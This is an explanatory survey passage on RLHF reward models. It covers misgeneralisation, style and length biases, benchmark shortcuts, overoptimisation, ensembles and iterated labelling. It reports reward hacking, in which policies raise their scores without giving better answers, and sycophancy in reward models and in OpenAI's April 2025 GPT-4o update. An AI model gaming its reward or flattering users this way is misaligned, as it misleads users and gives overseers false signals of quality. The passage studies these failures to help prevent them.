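A program error always accurately reports what happened when the code ran, and a known correct answer is right by definition, but a person's comment on a story may be vague, mistaken or a matter of taste. Luo and colleagues tried to imitate such comments by training only on those that GPT-5-nano wrote in the style of ordinary users. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still well above the 27.0% before training. But GPT-5-nano wrote both comments in a single response, so the casual ones may have been better informed than those of real users.

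### The same hours spent on comparisons

Comments take raters about three times as long as comparisons, so they would need to be about three times as useful to justify the time. At the average speeds of Scheurer and colleagues' raters, 5,000 comments take 253 hours and 5,000 comparisons take 85. The study collected equal numbers of each, and the comparisons gave better summaries even though the comments took far more of the raters' time.

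The comparison was uneven, however. The reward model chose among 64 summaries each time, while the model trained on revisions wrote only one. The 64 summaries also came from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the model trained on revisions had not learned this beforehand. A fair test would give both methods the same starting model, the same number of samples and the same hours of labelling.

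In 253 hours, the raters could have made about 14,800 comparisons. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured, tripling the dataset would add less than two points to reward-model accuracy. Once a developer has several thousand comparisons, it may therefore make sense to spend additional hours on comments, especially since comments and comparisons worked best together.

### Do stated reasons match choices?

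Training on reasons assumes that people know and report why they prefer one answer to another. Data from Scheurer and colleagues cast some doubt on this. In their study, the same rater named a summary's most important fault and wrote an ideal summary of the same post. Other workers judged that the ideal summaries dealt with the named fault only 74% of the time, so raters may not have followed their own advice in up to about a quarter of cases. Some of these omissions may have been forced by the 48-token limit, and the workers may have misjudged others.

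Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether people can correct a written description of their own preferences. They had a language model write reasons for choosing various options and condense them into ten dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. About 900 participants then made 20 choices each, either between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, some saw three inferences about their tastes. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength.

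A preference model limited to the ten dimensions predicted choices 8.1 percentage points more accurately for dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurately for films than a model limited to ten random dimensions. These gains came from the participants' choices alone. In the dilemmas, keeping or removing inferences added another 4.5 points and changing their strength added 2.3.

For films, changing the strength of inferences added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences made no significant difference (−0.7 points). Participants still clearly preferred the profiles that included these corrections. They may have been describing the viewers they would like to be, or the corrections may have been too crude to help. A person's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

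Even people who explain their reasons accurately can only mention what they noticed. In the earlier drug example, the labellers who missed the dangerous dose could have written careful, honest comments about tone and clarity, and a model trained on those comments would have learned nothing about the dose.

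## Reward models on unfamiliar prompts and answers

A reward model trained on perfect labels would still make errors, because it also has to score answers that nobody has judged. Such errors on inputs unlike the training data are called misgeneralisation. Chaudhari and colleagues consider it one of the main causes of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better answers.

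The argument assumes that the labels are perfect and the reward model fits them exactly. Let R* be the true reward, and let g be any function that is zero on the labelled answers and arbitrary everywhere else. R* + g fits the labels as well as R* does, so the labels alone can't rule out any score for any other answer. Such a problem is called underdetermined.

Chaudhari and colleagues use the two coverage ratios described earlier to distinguish two ways this can cause errors. The policy will receive prompts unlike any in the dataset if people have labelled only a small share of all possible prompts. It may also write unfamiliar answers to familiar prompts if people have labelled only a small share of the possible answers to the prompts in the dataset. Chaudhari and colleagues expect reward models to fail in both situations, since both ratios are tiny in practice.

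But training data covers only a tiny share of possible inputs in every language task. A spam filter is trained on a tiny share of possible emails, yet it works on most new ones. We can therefore infer from low coverage that errors are possible, but not how many there will be. Many functions fit the training data, and the number of errors depends on which one training finds. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that the network's ability to generalise also matters. A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which already represents many features of text, and training sets how much weight each feature gets.

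### When longer answers are also more accurate

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of only two features, accuracy and length. In every labelled pair, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and labellers choose it 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies a reward gap of 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit the labels perfectly.

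The new prompt is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" One answer is "1989," and the other is a paragraph about the Cold War that gives the year as 1991. The short answer is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Predicted chance of the labelled choice | Predicted chance of choosing "1989." |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
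| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

If both weights start at zero, training raises each in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two answers. If the differences are equal, training ends with the weights in the middle row. If the network represents length twice as strongly, so that the length feature differs by 2 instead of 1, the weights become 0.4 for accuracy and 0.8 for length. Length then accounts for 1.6 of the gap of 2, and the predicted chance of choosing "1989." falls to 23%.

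More labels of the same kind would not change this, but labels on a few pairs like the new one would. When a labeller picks the short, accurate answer, the function that uses only accuracy has a loss of 0.13, while the one that uses only length has a loss of 2.13.

Real reward models have thousands of features, and training changes the features as well as the weights. But the final score is usually still a weighted sum of the features, and real datasets contain similar correlations. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so this isn't necessarily a labelling mistake.

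Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found an even clearer case in the mathematics questions of the RewardBench test. Every correct solution had its final result in a box, and every wrong one had it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model was evidently using the format, but it must also have used something else, or its accuracy would have fallen below 50%.

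### What the base model contributes

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons have identical coverage ratios, so coverage can't explain any difference between them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two such models from a single developer, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The researchers used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

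The pattern held across ten leading reward models. Those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The base models' token probabilities showed the same difference before preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both base models with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to reduce the gap substantially, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two.

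Tests that use one-word answers to vague questions probably exaggerate the base model's influence on a reward model's scores, because few comparisons in a preference dataset resemble them. The comparisons should have more influence on the scores of ordinary answers, which are closer to what labellers saw.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Most tests of reward models assume that one answer is better for everybody. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, instead tested whether reward models' scores reflect what a particular prompt asks for. They had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 questions that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A new prompt was then written to suit each answer. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a short, formal answer, while a request to explain it at a safety workshop for teenagers suits a long,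 casual one.

The best of 24 reward models chose the suitable answer over an unsuitable one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had to pick the suitable answer out of four, the best result was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. Picking it out of four requires three correct comparisons, and if these were independent, 70% accuracy on each would give only 34%, so the errors must cluster on particular prompts.

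Each prompt also came in three wordings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model on pairs, ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. This is a strict measure, because swapping the two worst answers counts as a failure. A much larger general language model, with 235 billion parameters, was about as accurate when asked to rank the answers directly, but its rankings were consistent only 16% of the time.

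Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the data by hand. Careful human judges might not score 100% either, because people can disagree about which answer suits a request best. But disagreement about style can't explain why a reward model's ranking changes when only the wording of the request changes.

Adding a user's opinion to the prompt also changes the scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the right answer, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The five reward models tested then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The oldest did worst, but a much newer one reached 58%.

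InstructGPT, however, gives some evidence that training with human feedback can carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that it could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although its training data contained very little of either. They showed selected examples and did not measure how often this worked. InstructGPT also failed on some prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of questioning the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

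### Unfamiliar kinds of answers

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model confuses style with correctness. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the benchmark contains right and wrong answers in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, while the wrong answer has it in the hard pairs. A reward model that relied only on content would do equally well on both.

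*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on the hard pairs. Their average accuracy was 52.5%, barely better than guessing, with individual results from 45% to 60%. The paper also collected real votes from the Chatbot Arena site in which people's choices went against the style cues, and the five models agreed with those votes only 33% of the time. The test contains only pairs selected to be misleading, so this figure isn't their accuracy on ordinary votes, but a reward model that ignored style should still have done better than 50%.

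Reward models can respond to many other features of style, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text (*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, 2026). Fein and colleagues found that rewards were weakly correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but every reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4. A policy could therefore gain or lose reward because of the model family it comes from.

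The direction of a bias can also change. Fein and colleagues measured length bias with school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with right ones that averaged either 171 or 477 words. An older reward model picked the right answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected data to remove the preference for length, picked the right answer more often when it was short, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one.

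Reward models may also penalise hedging too much or too little. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, reward-model accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. InstructGPT, by contrast, hedged even on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues think this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model knows, and the reward model then rewarded hedging too widely.

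Changes that preserve meaning can still alter how a reward model ranks answers. Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench examples, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. The researchers usually changed both answers in the same way, so the better answer should have stayed better. The table shows the effect on a reward model they trained in the standard way.

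| Type of example | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% |

These averages include some deliberately adversarial changes. One added the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. Paraphrasing alone caused much smaller drops on chat and reasoning examples, between 5 and 7 points. The drop on safety examples was 12 points, more than the average of 9 for all the changes. Paraphrases are closer to what a reward model would receive in ordinary use, although a policy in training may also produce some of the stranger inputs.

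### Unfamiliar raters

A reward model can predict its own labellers' choices well and still be wrong about other people's. Training on more prompts and answers would not fix this if those people want something different.

Ouyang and colleagues found little sign of the problem. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted the preferences of the left-out labellers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. Separately, labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had.

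The loss of 2.8 points is small compared with the failures on changed wording and style, which suggests that InstructGPT's reward models had learned more than the habits of particular individuals. But the five groups came from one pool of labellers, who had worked from the same instructions and whom OpenAI had selected partly for their agreement with its researchers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the reward models would have predicted the choices of medical specialists, or of people who disagreed with OpenAI's instructions.

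### Why benchmark scores can mislead

A perfect reward model can't score 100% on a benchmark if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose each label is right with probability p, and the reward model finds the truly better answer with probability q. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If 82% of the labels are correct, a perfect reward model scores 82%. InstructGPT's score of 72.4% would then correspond to a true accuracy of 85%, assuming the reward model's mistakes are independent of the labellers'. If it has learned the labellers' mistakes, repeating them raises its score, and its true accuracy may be below 85%.

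In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the best automatic judges reached about 70% accuracy on one test. That would be poor if 100% were possible but almost perfect if noisy labels limited the score to 72%. Noisy labels can't explain the failures on mathematics problems with known answers.

Benchmarks can also contain the shortcuts they are supposed to detect. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, for surface features that predict the labels. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label with 100% precision. In the questions about staying on topic, most of the strongest predictors were length and formatting. A reward model could therefore do well on parts of the benchmark without judging content. None of the 95 features tested was a significant predictor in the questions about following precise instructions.

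In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) chose test pairs by where reward models disagreed, instead of using a fixed set. They took 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks, rewrote them to be more varied and difficult, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. For every two of the ten reward models tested, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two disagreed most. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which answer was better in each of the resulting 450 pairs.

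The reward models agreed with the judge between 25% and 92% of the time. These rates differ from ordinary accuracies because they come from cases where two reward models chose opposite answers. Only one of the two can match the judge, so the average has to be about 50%, however good or bad the models are. The test shows which reward model is more often right when they disagree, but not how often they are all wrong together.

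Its ranking differed sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Fein and colleagues describe as the leader on RewardBench 2, came last. An older and larger model from the same developer came first.

Length may explain part of this. In one printed example, the question is what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers correctly reject the myth of mass suicide, but a Skywork model favoured the shorter one and Claude favoured the longer. This fits the finding that some newer reward models penalise length. It could also mean that Claude overvalues detail, though three researchers who judged 200 of the pairs agreed with Claude 94.5% of the time.

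Accuracy can mislead even when every label is right, because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how quickly a policy improves under different reward models. The important quantity is reward variance, the average squared distance between the score of one of the policy's answers and the mean score of its answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

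(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose the policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the answers correctly, but their scores have variances of 0.0001 and 0.25, so the minimum time is about 14 times as long with the first model. Developers could remove the difference by multiplying the first model's scores by 50. But if they rescale scores to a fixed range, and some nonsense answer that the policy never writes scores −1, the good and bad answers may still have similar scores.

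Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate model can misrank most answers as long as it clearly separates the ones that matter for improvement. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the conclusion that accuracy alone is a poor guide for choosing a reward model. The best reward model can also depend on the policy, since a reward model may clearly separate one policy's typical answers but give another's nearly equal scores.

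Developers can address part of this problem by testing a reward model on answers from the policy they plan to train. They would still need to check the spread of the scores as well as their order.

### What improves generalisation

Several methods have produced measurable improvements, but the figures below come from different tests and reward models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Test | Before | After |
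|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the weight on several style features | Hard pairs in RM-Bench | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| The same method | Arena votes that conflict with style | 33% | 51% |
| Training paraphrases to receive similar scores | Difficult chat examples after rewording and other changes | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 4,500 pairs that reward models disputed | RewardBench 2 | 56.8% | 59.9% |
| Removing the length feature | Picking the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems | 62.1% | 62.8% |

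Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer, which gave the first two results, changes only the weights in the reward model's last layer. It first learns how the network represents features such as length and confidence, partly from answers rewritten to be longer or shorter. It then subtracts some of each feature's influence:

new weights = w − λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] C

where w is the list of original weights, C is the direction associated with the feature, and λ sets how much to remove. In the Berlin Wall example with weights of 0.4 and 0.8, removing the length weight entirely would leave only accuracy, and the predicted chance of choosing "1989." would rise from 23% to 60%.

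In real data, C may also include some of what makes longer answers better, so removing it can discard useful information. Liu and colleagues therefore limit how much each edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons. For a new dataset, the method can choose edits without labels, but someone still has to list the possible features in advance. It raised the hard RM-Bench score by twice as much as RRM, an existing method that requires further training. But the edited models still did no better than guessing on the misleading Arena votes.

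Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training has a clearer drawback. On difficult chat examples, it reduced the accuracy drop on changed inputs from 16.6 points to 8.7, but partly because accuracy on the original examples fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. That loss was larger than the 3.6 points gained on the changed examples. The trade-off was better for ordinary chat, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points on the original examples and rose by 4.3 on the changed ones. The training also helped with changes other than paraphrases. When the researchers used the reward models for alignment, outputs obtained with the paraphrase-trained model won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs obtained with the standard one.

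The disputed pairs that Luo, Cao and colleagues used for fine-tuning helped most with mathematics and with questions that have several equally good answers, but accuracy on staying on topic fell by 5.4 points. Choosing examples where reward models disagree seems useful, but the examples still have to cover the abilities a developer wants to keep.

Some features are harder to remove than length. Fein and colleagues tried to subtract the tendency to agree with users, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Liu and colleagues report that policies trained with their edited reward model were less sycophantic and similar in overall quality, but measuring overall quality might not reveal that a policy had begun to contradict users who were right.

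Removing one feature can also make a reward model rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies confidence and sycophancy as the most likely replacements when developers correct for length. If accuracy, length and confidence always occur together and start out equally strong, each gets a weight of 0.67. Retraining without length raises the other two weights to 1, so the reward model relies more on confidence.

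Developers can also average the scores of several reward models. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), earlier research found that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models often share errors. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that reward models built on different base models would share fewer of them. Using different base models would not help with errors that all the reward models learn from the same comparisons, such as a preference for longer answers.

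## What training does with the reward model's errors

Scoring an answer wrongly does little harm while the policy almost never produces that answer. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not the scores are correct. An error that affected one answer in a hundred before training can affect almost half of all answers afterwards.

### The policy that training aims at

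For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective (the average score minus the KL penalty) is

π_best(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where π₀ is the reference model, r is the reward model's score and Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no policy does better, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the score, which gives r(y) = β log[π_best(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any policy π gives

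β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_best)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π_best and positive otherwise, so π_best has a higher total than any other policy.

Overrating one answer by e points multiplies its odds relative to every other answer by exp(e / β). With an error of 6 points, that factor is 4.5 if β is 4, 403 if β is 1, and about 10¹³⁰ at InstructGPT's β of 0.02.

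### One overrated answer

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model writes a passable one 50% of the time, a good one 49% of the time and a useless one 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the average true reward before training is 1.48. The reward model scores the passable and good answers correctly but gives the useless one a 6.

At β = 1, the three values of π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) are 1.36, 3.62 and 4.03, which add up to 9.01. The useless answer's share is 4.03 / 9.01, or about 45%, and the average true reward falls to 0.95. The table compares this with other values of β and with a reward model that makes no errors.

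| β | Share of useless answers | Average score from the faulty reward model | Average true reward, faulty reward model | Average true reward, correct reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1.54 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 3% | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 9% | 1.99 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 45% | 3.64 | 0.95 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 5.92 | 0.03 | 1.88 |

A developer who watches only the reward model's score would choose the bottom row. Even the best β for the faulty reward model, about 3.5, yields 1.51, a gain of 0.03, compared with a gain of 0.24 for the correct reward model at β = 1.

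### Calculating the loss

Chaudhari and colleagues derive a formula for how much true reward a policy loses because its reward model is imperfect. For one prompt, they say the loss is proportional to the sum over all answers of

π₀(y) · |exp(R*(y) / β) − exp(r(y) / β)| · R*(y)

where R* is the true reward. In the example, only the useless answer has a wrong score, and its true reward is 0. Every term is therefore zero and the formula predicts no loss, but the actual loss at β = 1 is 1.72 − 0.95, or 0.77.

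The derivation goes wrong when it drops Z, because the two policies it compares have different values of Z, 4.99 with the correct reward model and 9.01 with the faulty one. The useless answer causes the loss by taking probability from the other two answers, and a formula without Z can't represent that. The formula can also give a nonzero loss when there is none. If a perfect reward model added 1 to every score, Z and each exponential would grow by the same factor and the policy would stay the same, but the sum would be 14.8. The loss isn't proportional to the sum either, since the sum is 0 when the loss is 0.77 and 14.8 when the loss is 0.

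Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, keep Z and obtain an exact result. For one prompt, it is equivalent to

loss = −Cov(R*, w), where w(y) = exp(e(y) / β) / average of exp(e / β)

Here e(y) is the reward model's error on answer y. The covariance and the average are over answers from the policy that training with a perfect reward model would produce. The weight w is an answer's probability after training with the faulty reward model, divided by its probability under that policy. In the example, w is 0.55 for the passable and good answers and 223 for the useless one.

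If the error is the same for every answer, w is always 1 and no true reward is lost. Errors that favour worse answers lower the true reward, while errors that favour better answers can raise it. For example, if the only error were scoring the good answer 3 instead of 2, the average true reward at β = 1 would rise from 1.72 to 1.88, but the policy would also move further from the reference model.

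Chaudhari and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds after the correction. Errors act through exp(e / β), so a larger β limits the damage they do but also reduces the benefit of correct scores. Their formula covers only prompts that are missing from the labelled data, so it leaves out errors on new answers to prompts in that data.

The overrated answer's odds grow exponentially with the error and with 1/β. The loss levels off, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as growing exponentially. In the example it can't exceed 2, the difference between the best and worst answers.

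Both analyses also assume that training reaches the optimal policy. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests on summarisation and safety, PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of the highest score achievable at a given KL divergence. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to it. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction in which errors push a policy than to where a particular training run will end.

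### True reward rises, then falls

A policy is overoptimised when its score keeps rising after its true reward has started to fall. Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study at OpenAI. It replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 90,000 training comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised against the smaller models, and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

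True reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Under the reinforcement learning formula, true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It falls back to its starting level when d is 2.7 times as large, which means a KL divergence 7.4 times as large. The best-of-N formula was based on samples of up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

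Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers so unlike the training data that the scores no longer track quality. Random errors alone would not produce such a fall. If quality and error were independent and followed normal distributions with the same spread, true reward would keep rising, but half as fast as the score.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true rewards and less overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment could not capture mistakes by human labellers, because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition.

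### What later studies add

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

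Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

When K is smaller than log M, the limit on KL divergence constrains the policy. When K is larger, the data do, and moving further from the reference model risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

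The experiments increased M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest reward models, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained only 57%. The returns from more comparisons are therefore very small, since going from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

However, a developer can't just set K to log M, because the full rule includes a factor for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, which is hard to know in advance. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers, the largest sample tested, gives a KL divergence of about 8, whereas reinforcement learning can exceed 200. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence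 than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an unusually early fall in accuracy in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was only 0.007 at step 45. If this figure is per token, as training software often reports it, the total over 300 tokens would be about 2, so the policy may have moved further than it seems.

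A comparison on 320 questions confirmed that training had made the model less accurate. The fully trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers had also become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. This is strong evidence that optimising an imperfect reward can make a policy's answers worse, whether or not the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

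### Strengthening the KL penalty

A stronger KL penalty also holds the policy back from good answers, so the best β depends on how common serious errors are. Suppose the reward model makes the error in the example on half of all prompts and is correct on the rest. Of the values in the table, β = 2 then gives the highest average true reward, 1.54. If the reward model makes the error on only one prompt in ten, β = 0.5 gives the highest average, 1.69. That average hides the failure on the affected prompts, where the policy gives the useless answer 98% of the time.

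In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty was no better than stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty increased the reward model's score without measurably increasing true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Developers can estimate the effect of β before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to calculate the optimal policy's true reward by sampling answers from the reference model and weighting each one by exp(r(y) / β). The method requires a more trustworthy judgement of the sampled answers, but no trial training run. Fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough in their tests.

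The estimate is least reliable when β is small, because rare answers with high scores then matter most. In the example, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of not containing the useless answer, in which case the developer would see no sign of the error that training will amplify.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by taking their average or minimum. If one of five models gives the useless answer a 6 and the other four correctly give it a 0, the answer's average score is 1.2. At β = 1, the policy's average true reward is then 1.72, the same to two decimal places as with a correct reward model.

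The minimum and the median need an extra precaution. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, so one model could score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others. The minimum would then always come from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small penalty that keeps the average of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

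Researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately. The largest reward models chose summaries by best-of-N, and a bigger reward model then judged these against the starting policy's summaries. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretrained model, and 90% with five pretrained separately. The bigger model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, which may have inflated these results. Ensembles also did better when an independent language model was the judge, but its judgements showed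 more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

The reward models in the ensemble all shared some errors, so combining their scores could not remove them. After training for helpfulness, about half the answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Training for better summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong.

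Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty near their training data, but that far from it the models can all agree on a wrong score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, its policy approaches the one that the average reward model would produce, and independent errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n models. Going from 5 models to 20 would halve the independent errors, but any error in the average itself would remain.

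### Labelling the new policy's answers

New comparisons can correct an error because training has made the overrated answer common. In the example, only 2% of random pairs from the reference model would pit the useless answer against a different one, compared with 49% after training at β = 1. A few dozen new labels would then probably reveal an error that thousands of old labels had barely covered.

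Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. At the distance where true reward would peak in a single round, four rounds would produce about 2.4 times the gain. Each additional round would add less than the one before.

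Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold reward model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. After one round, true reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, policies that had restarted from the reference model each time kept a positive true reward even at high KL divergence. Improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

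Pooling all the comparisons worked best, but it also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first. Training only on the latest comparisons still prevented the collapse, so the fresh labels helped even without an increase in data.

Wolf and colleagues also found that errors from early rounds could persist in the policy. When they continued training from the latest policy instead of restarting from the reference model, average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting is safer, but it also discards useful learning. Averaging the reward models from all rounds was hardly better than using the latest one, except when the reward models were larger.

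*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes another way to keep the reward model current. In one of its examples, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. The proposed method gives the reward model information from the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy produces while processing text, so that scoring can adapt as the policy changes. The paper shows that these states look clearly different when the policy is exploiting the reward model. Human labels remain useful, however, because a change in the policy's behaviour doesn't by itself show whether people like the result.

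Fresh labels correct a reward model that misjudges what people prefer, but they don't help when people prefer something that is bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

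The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

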